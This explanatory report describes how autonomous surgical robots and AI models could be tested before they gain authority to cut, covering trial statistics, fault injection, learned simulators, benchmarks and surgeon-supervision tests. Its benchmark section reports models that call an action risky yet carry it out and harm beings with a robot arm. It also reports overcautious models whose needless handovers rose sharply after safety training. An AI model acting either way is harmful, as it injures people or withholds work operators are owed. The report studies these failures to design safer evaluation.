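- **Time to a safe state:** how long the robot takes to reach a safe state after a fault begins.

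Suppose three robots each perform 1,000 gallbladder operations. In 50 of each robot's operations, the view is too poor to identify the cystic duct with confidence, and in 20 of those 50 the robot picks the wrong tube. Surgeons reject 80% of the wrong proposals they see.

| | Never asks | Asks when unsure | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of tube | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Missed questions | 50 | 10 | 0 |
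| Needless questions | 0 | 60 | 950 |
| Wrong cuts done alone | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong cuts that a surgeon approved | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients injured | 20 | 8 | 4 |

All three robots have a success rate of 98%, but the first injures five times as many patients as the third. The third robot's result also depends on the surgeons staying alert. If 950 needless questions tired them so much that they caught only one wrong proposal in twenty, the robot would injure 19 patients.

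Testers should separately measure how long the machine takes to reach a safe state, because an alarm that sounds after the scissors have closed is too late to prevent the cut. A test should count a stop as a success only if it comes before the commit point.

### How many trials

A series of trials without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

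upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

SRT-H's eight successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without a major bile duct injury to show that its rate of such injuries is below 0.3%, which is within the human range of 0.15% to 0.36%. It would need about 1,580 operations if one injury occurred, and about 2,100 if two did.

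A good robot can easily fail this test. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the limit, would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. Showing that a robot is better than surgeons is even harder. A randomised trial would need about 15,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. Together, the two groups would be about three times as large as the whole German record of ROBODOC.

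The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the patients who come later. If one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, 1,000 operations include about 100 such patients, and a perfect record in those 100 leaves an upper bound of 3% for that group. Repeated cuts on the same few organs are not independent trials.

Testing whether a robot asks when it should takes far fewer trials than waiting for injuries. Suppose a robot picks the wrong tube to cut in 2% of operations. Researchers could set up 59 situations in which it picks the wrong tube and see whether it asks before cutting. If it asks every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails to ask in at most 5% of such situations, so it should cut the wrong tube without asking in fewer than 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of operations. Showing the same thing by waiting for natural errors would take about 3,000 operations. This estimate holds only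 if the 2% is accurate and the artificial situations are as hard as the natural ones.

### Faults introduced on purpose

Engineers can create such situations through *fault injection*, which means deliberately corrupting a robot's software, sensors or messages and watching what happens. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) did this in a simulator of the RAVEN II, a research robot. Each fault gave a chosen variable, such as the grasper's angle, a false value for a set duration.

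*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes experiments on a surgeon-steered robot that found several hazards its safety mechanisms missed. When engineers intermittently set the velocity to zero during start-up, the instruments overshot their home position and hit the floor of the surgical field. Another fault made the software switch repeatedly between start-up and emergency stop, so the left and right arms fell out of sync. The robot would have passed a test that recorded only whether the emergency stop had triggered, even though a stop that keeps switching on and off is not a safe state.

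When an AI model controls a robot, engineers also need to know whether a bad response comes from the model or the machinery. *Alpha* (2026) addresses this by testing a language model and a simple scripted planner on the same faults, in 75 simulated episodes each.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* reports the most detailed recent results. Its detector learned only from successful demonstrations. It sounds an alarm when the difference between the camera image and the image the robot's commands should have produced is larger than in any of 19 successful runs. The researchers tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue. Of the 320 failed runs, they caused 230 themselves, for example by opening the gripper, freezing the camera or adding drops of blood to the image. The other 90 were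 natural failures of the robot's trained model.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of the failures and gave a false alarm in 2 of 80 successful runs. But it caught 98.7% of the failures the researchers caused and only 87.8% of the natural ones, so its miss rate was about nine times as high for natural failures. Faults that engineers think of tend to be more obvious than faults that arise on their own. With a fixed camera, the detector caught only 46.2% of all failures, so the wrist-camera result may not carry over to an ordinary endoscope.

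On average, the detector raised an alarm 0.98 seconds after a failure began. That is soon enough to deal with a slipping grasp, but scissors can close in less time. The study counted alarms raised at any point after a failure began, so its 95.6% figure does not measure how many failures a robot could have stopped before a commit point.

A detector can also raise more needless alarms when it moves from simulation to real equipment. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. Its failure predictors caught at least 99.3% of failures in simulation. On a physical model, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs, where it often crossed the warning threshold. A surgeon who relied on these warnings might pull the wire back unnecessarily. Developers should therefore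 set the threshold on the physical robot, even if they train the detector in simulation.

### Learned simulators

A thousand trials on pig organs would take a long time and cost a lot. Conventional simulators are cheaper to run, but they model soft tissue poorly. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, instead trained a video model on recordings from a da Vinci research robot. It works in a loop:

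1. The simulator starts with a real image from the endoscope.
2. The robot's trained model, or policy, chooses its next movements from that image.
3. The simulator generates the next 12 video frames, showing what those movements would do.
4. The policy receives the last of these frames and chooses again.
5. When the run ends, people or a separate trained model judge from the video whether the task succeeded.

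The team compared simulated and real success for six policies on four sewing tasks. The correlation was 0.72 when people judged the videos and 0.76 when a model did (1 would be a perfect match). Simulated success accounted for a little more than half of the variation in real success. Part of the mismatch is probably due to chance, because each policy had only ten real trials per task.

The simulator also overestimated success rates by 14 to 15 percentage points. Sometimes it showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. When the team left failed attempts out of the training data, the overestimate grew to 32.5 points. This error is especially bad for testing when a robot should ask, because turning near misses into successes removes the cases in which the robot should have stopped.

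Zbinden and colleagues also tested a version of SRT-H that uses only the endoscope. It successfully placed clips and cut the cystic duct in eight of nine attempts in simulation and seven of nine on the real robot. Nine attempts are too few to show that the simulator is accurate. But the simulated failures included scissors that missed the duct or cut the wrong tube, so the simulator can at least produce the error that matters most.

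*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) describes a newer surgical simulator that runs in real time. The overall correlation between policies' performance in the simulator and on the real robot was 0.70, but it was −0.39 for passing a needle between instruments and −0.24 for tying knots. In those two tasks, policies that did better in the simulator tended to do worse on the real robot. The simulator often drew the thread incorrectly where the thread crossed itself. A duct crossing an artery could cause similar errors.

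Simulators for general-purpose robots appear to be much more accurate than surgical ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies. That figure compares overall scores, which are less noisy than results for single tasks, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks.

For now, learned simulators are better at finding dangerous behaviour than at proving its absence. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used image-editing software to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace. The team kept only ambiguous scenes, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe, and then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour with a real robot and real props. Surgical researchers could similarly edit an image to swap the duct and the artery,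 or to cover part of the duct with blood. If the machine made a wrong cut in simulation, they could repeat the test on an animal organ. A wrong cut there would confirm the error even if the simulator is unreliable.

### Benchmarks for physical danger

Another type of test checks whether an AI model recognises danger at all. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, simulated 91 hazardous household scenes, such as an open microwave with a cat in the path of its door. They first asked twelve models whether carrying out an instruction, such as "close the microwave", would be risky. Then they gave the same models control of a robot arm and the same instructions.

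| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused while controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-6 Luna was the best of these five models at judging risk, but it caused the most harm. A written test of whether a model understands surgical danger could therefore be very misleading about how it would behave while operating. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm only because it failed at 94% of the tasks. An early surgical robot could have a low injury rate for the same reason, in which case the rate would rise as the robot became more skilful.

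In about half of the harmful runs, the models' written reasoning never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the share of harmful runs from 37% to 30%. When models refused, 88% of the refusals came before the arm had moved. The household hazards were all visible from the start. In surgery the reason to stop often appears partway through, so a surgical benchmark should introduce some hazards after the robot has begun.

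Chang and colleagues also had to tell the models that everything in the images was real, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it. A model that treats a test as make-believe may behave differently with a real patient.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at when a robot should call for help. The models saw a sequence of images of a robot at work and chose one of six responses, including recovering alone and handing over to a person. Recovering alone was correct only if the failure had done no irreversible harm and the robot had a workable remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over 22% of the failures it could have dealt with and kept control in 9% of the cases that needed a person.

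The team then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. Before training, the model tried to recover alone in 53% of the cases that needed a person, and afterwards in none. But its needless handovers rose from 7% to 56%. The overall score for complete decisions rose from 13% to 27%, which on its own would not reveal this shift towards handing over. The percentages imply that only 53 test cases needed a person, so even with no failures in the test, the true failure rate could be more than 5%.

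These scores also depend on people agreeing about the right response. When three more experts labelled a sample of the examples, their majority label matched the official answer in 92% to 94% of cases. Surgeons may well disagree more often about when the view is clear enough to cut, so a panel should decide in which cases the robot should ask before anyone sees what it did.

Neither benchmark involved a real robot or an operation, and the models they tested were not trained to perform surgery. A surgical version could follow *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal and Kalashnikov, 2025), which built its test partly from accounts of real injuries. Videos of operations that ended in a bile duct injury would be an obvious source.

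### Testing the surgeon

Research on autonomous surgical assistants often reports nothing about human factors. Colan and colleagues read 96 papers in full for their review and excluded 41 for this reason.

The most direct test of a surgeon's supervision is to plant wrong proposals and count how many the surgeon rejects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

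According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has tested people during live ultrasound scanning, which is closer to surgery than reading a mammogram is because the image moves.

The experiment also made errors unusually common, at 30% of the later suggestions. People tend to catch fewer errors when errors are rare, so a surgical test should plant them at a realistic rate. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 planted errors, so if 2% of proposals are wrong, the surgeons have to review about 3,000 proposals. They could do this on recorded operations or in a simulator, where approving a wrong cut would not injure anyone.

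The test also needs a comparison without AI. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons with five or six years of postgraduate experience identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy without AI assistance. A surgeon who cannot find a structure alone has little chance of noticing that a robot has marked it wrongly.

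It also matters whether people form their own view first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested participants' interpretations of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than those of the mammogram readers. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to forming a view first, but a surgical test could easily compare showing the AI's answer before and after people form their own view.

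Even senior surgeons may approve AI answers too readily. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that surgeons rated AI answers about difficult heart cases. After seeing experts' answers, they withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and added it in only 2.6%.

A second kind of test measures situation awareness by freezing the scene. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* used a version of this test with intensive care teams. Trainers stopped a simulated emergency after about five minutes and gave everyone 13 questions, which experts had written from the goals of the exercise. For a surgeon supervising a robot, testers could blank the screen and ask which tube is between the jaws, whether the last clip has closed, and what the robot will do next. Unlike in the console experiment, the outcome cannot affect the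 answers, although a surgeon who expects a freeze may watch more closely.

The third test is a takeover the surgeon does not expect. It should come at a random moment, preferably after a long stretch without problems, and sometimes while the robot is holding tissue. Researchers should record when the surgeon first takes control and when the instruments reach a safe state. The slowest results matter more than the average. If 59 randomly timed takeovers by different surgeons all finish within the time limit, the researchers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such takeovers would.

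### Widening authority in stages

The following sequence of stages is a synthesis of the evidence from surgical robots, defibrillators and software agents. No regulator or professional body has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative. Each irreversible step would go through the stages separately, so a robot might have reached a later stage for placing clips than for cutting ducts.

| Stage | What the robot may do | When to move up | When to fall back |
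|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Mark the cut on the screen while the surgeon makes it | No wrong proposal without a warning in 300 operations, and a safe state in time after every injected fault | Stop using the proposals if errors cluster in one group of patients |
| 2. Confirmation | Cut after the surgeon says yes | No wrong proposal in 1,000 operations, and a case that waiting for an answer harms patients | A wrong cut, or a fall in the surgeons' catch rate |
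| 3. Veto | Cut unless the surgeon says no in time | No wrong attempt in 2,000 operations | A wrong cut, or surgeons who stop planted errors too late |
| 4. Action alone | Cut and record the evidence for it | – | A wrong cut, or a change of software, camera or type of patient |

The first stage can produce a lot of evidence at almost no risk, because gallbladder removal is common and the robot does not touch the patient. But the surgeon prepares every view, so the results may not hold for a robot that also dissects the tissue.

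At the second stage, a wrong proposal has to count as the robot's error even if the surgeon rejects it. Otherwise an alert surgeon would make an unreliable robot look ready for more authority.

The inequality for asking is also not enough on its own to decide promotion. With the invented values from the earlier example, confirmation stops being worth the delay once the robot's error rate falls below about 0.31%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 960 operations without a wrong proposal. But if the surgeons catch only 5% of errors, the same inequality favours acting over asking even when the robot is wrong in nearly one case in twenty, so inattentive supervision would become a reason to remove supervision. The robot's own error rate should therefore have to meet the standard, whatever the catch rate is.

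Many steps, such as cutting the cystic duct, should always require the surgeon's confirmation. The later stages, in which the machine acts without waiting for confirmation, suit steps where delay is dangerous, such as closing a bleeding vessel when the surgeon cannot respond in time.

After a single wrong cut, every copy of the robot should go back to asking for confirmation. This may seem harsh, since even an excellent robot will eventually make a wrong cut, but patients can still have the operation while investigators look for the cause.

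### Rare events and software updates

A serious objection to any such scheme is that no fixed test can cover events too rare to appear in it, or software that changes after it. For example, an event that occurs in one operation in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. If surgeons used the robot for 750,000 operations a year, the event would affect about 75 patients a year.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing how a robot responds to unfamiliar situations in general, without trying to list them all. The failure detector that learned only from successful runs caught all 20 simulated runs in which the needle started in an unfamiliar place, taking 3.4 seconds on average. This approach does not work when a dangerous situation looks normal, as when the main bile duct resembles the cystic duct.

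Hospitals have to find the rest by monitoring operations after release. They would have to pool their records, because it takes about 30,000 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 event at least once. The records would need to include the software version and whether the robot or the surgeon started each movement, both of which MAUDE lacks. Wachs reports that participants in the 2025 workshop on medical robotics also named the lack of standard evaluation methods as an obstacle. Without standard methods, pooled records on different makers' robots would be hard to compare.

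Part of testing a software update is easier, because the maker can replay old cases. It can give the new version the images recorded just before 1,000 earlier cuts and check whether the software chooses the same tube and asks in the same places. Surgeons then need to review only the cases where the software's response has changed. The maker should compare questions as well as choices, because training the small model in *EmbodiSafety* improved its overall score but made needless handovers eight times as common.

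Replay cannot test how tissue would respond to new movements, because a recording does not react. The maker would have to repeat the fault tests and organ trials, then return the robot to confirmation until it had a new record. If each new version needed 1,000 confirmed operations, a maker that changed the cutting software every month might never get past confirmation. The maker could update less often, or keep the software that chooses the cut unchanged while improving the rest, as long as the changes did not alter the images that software receives.
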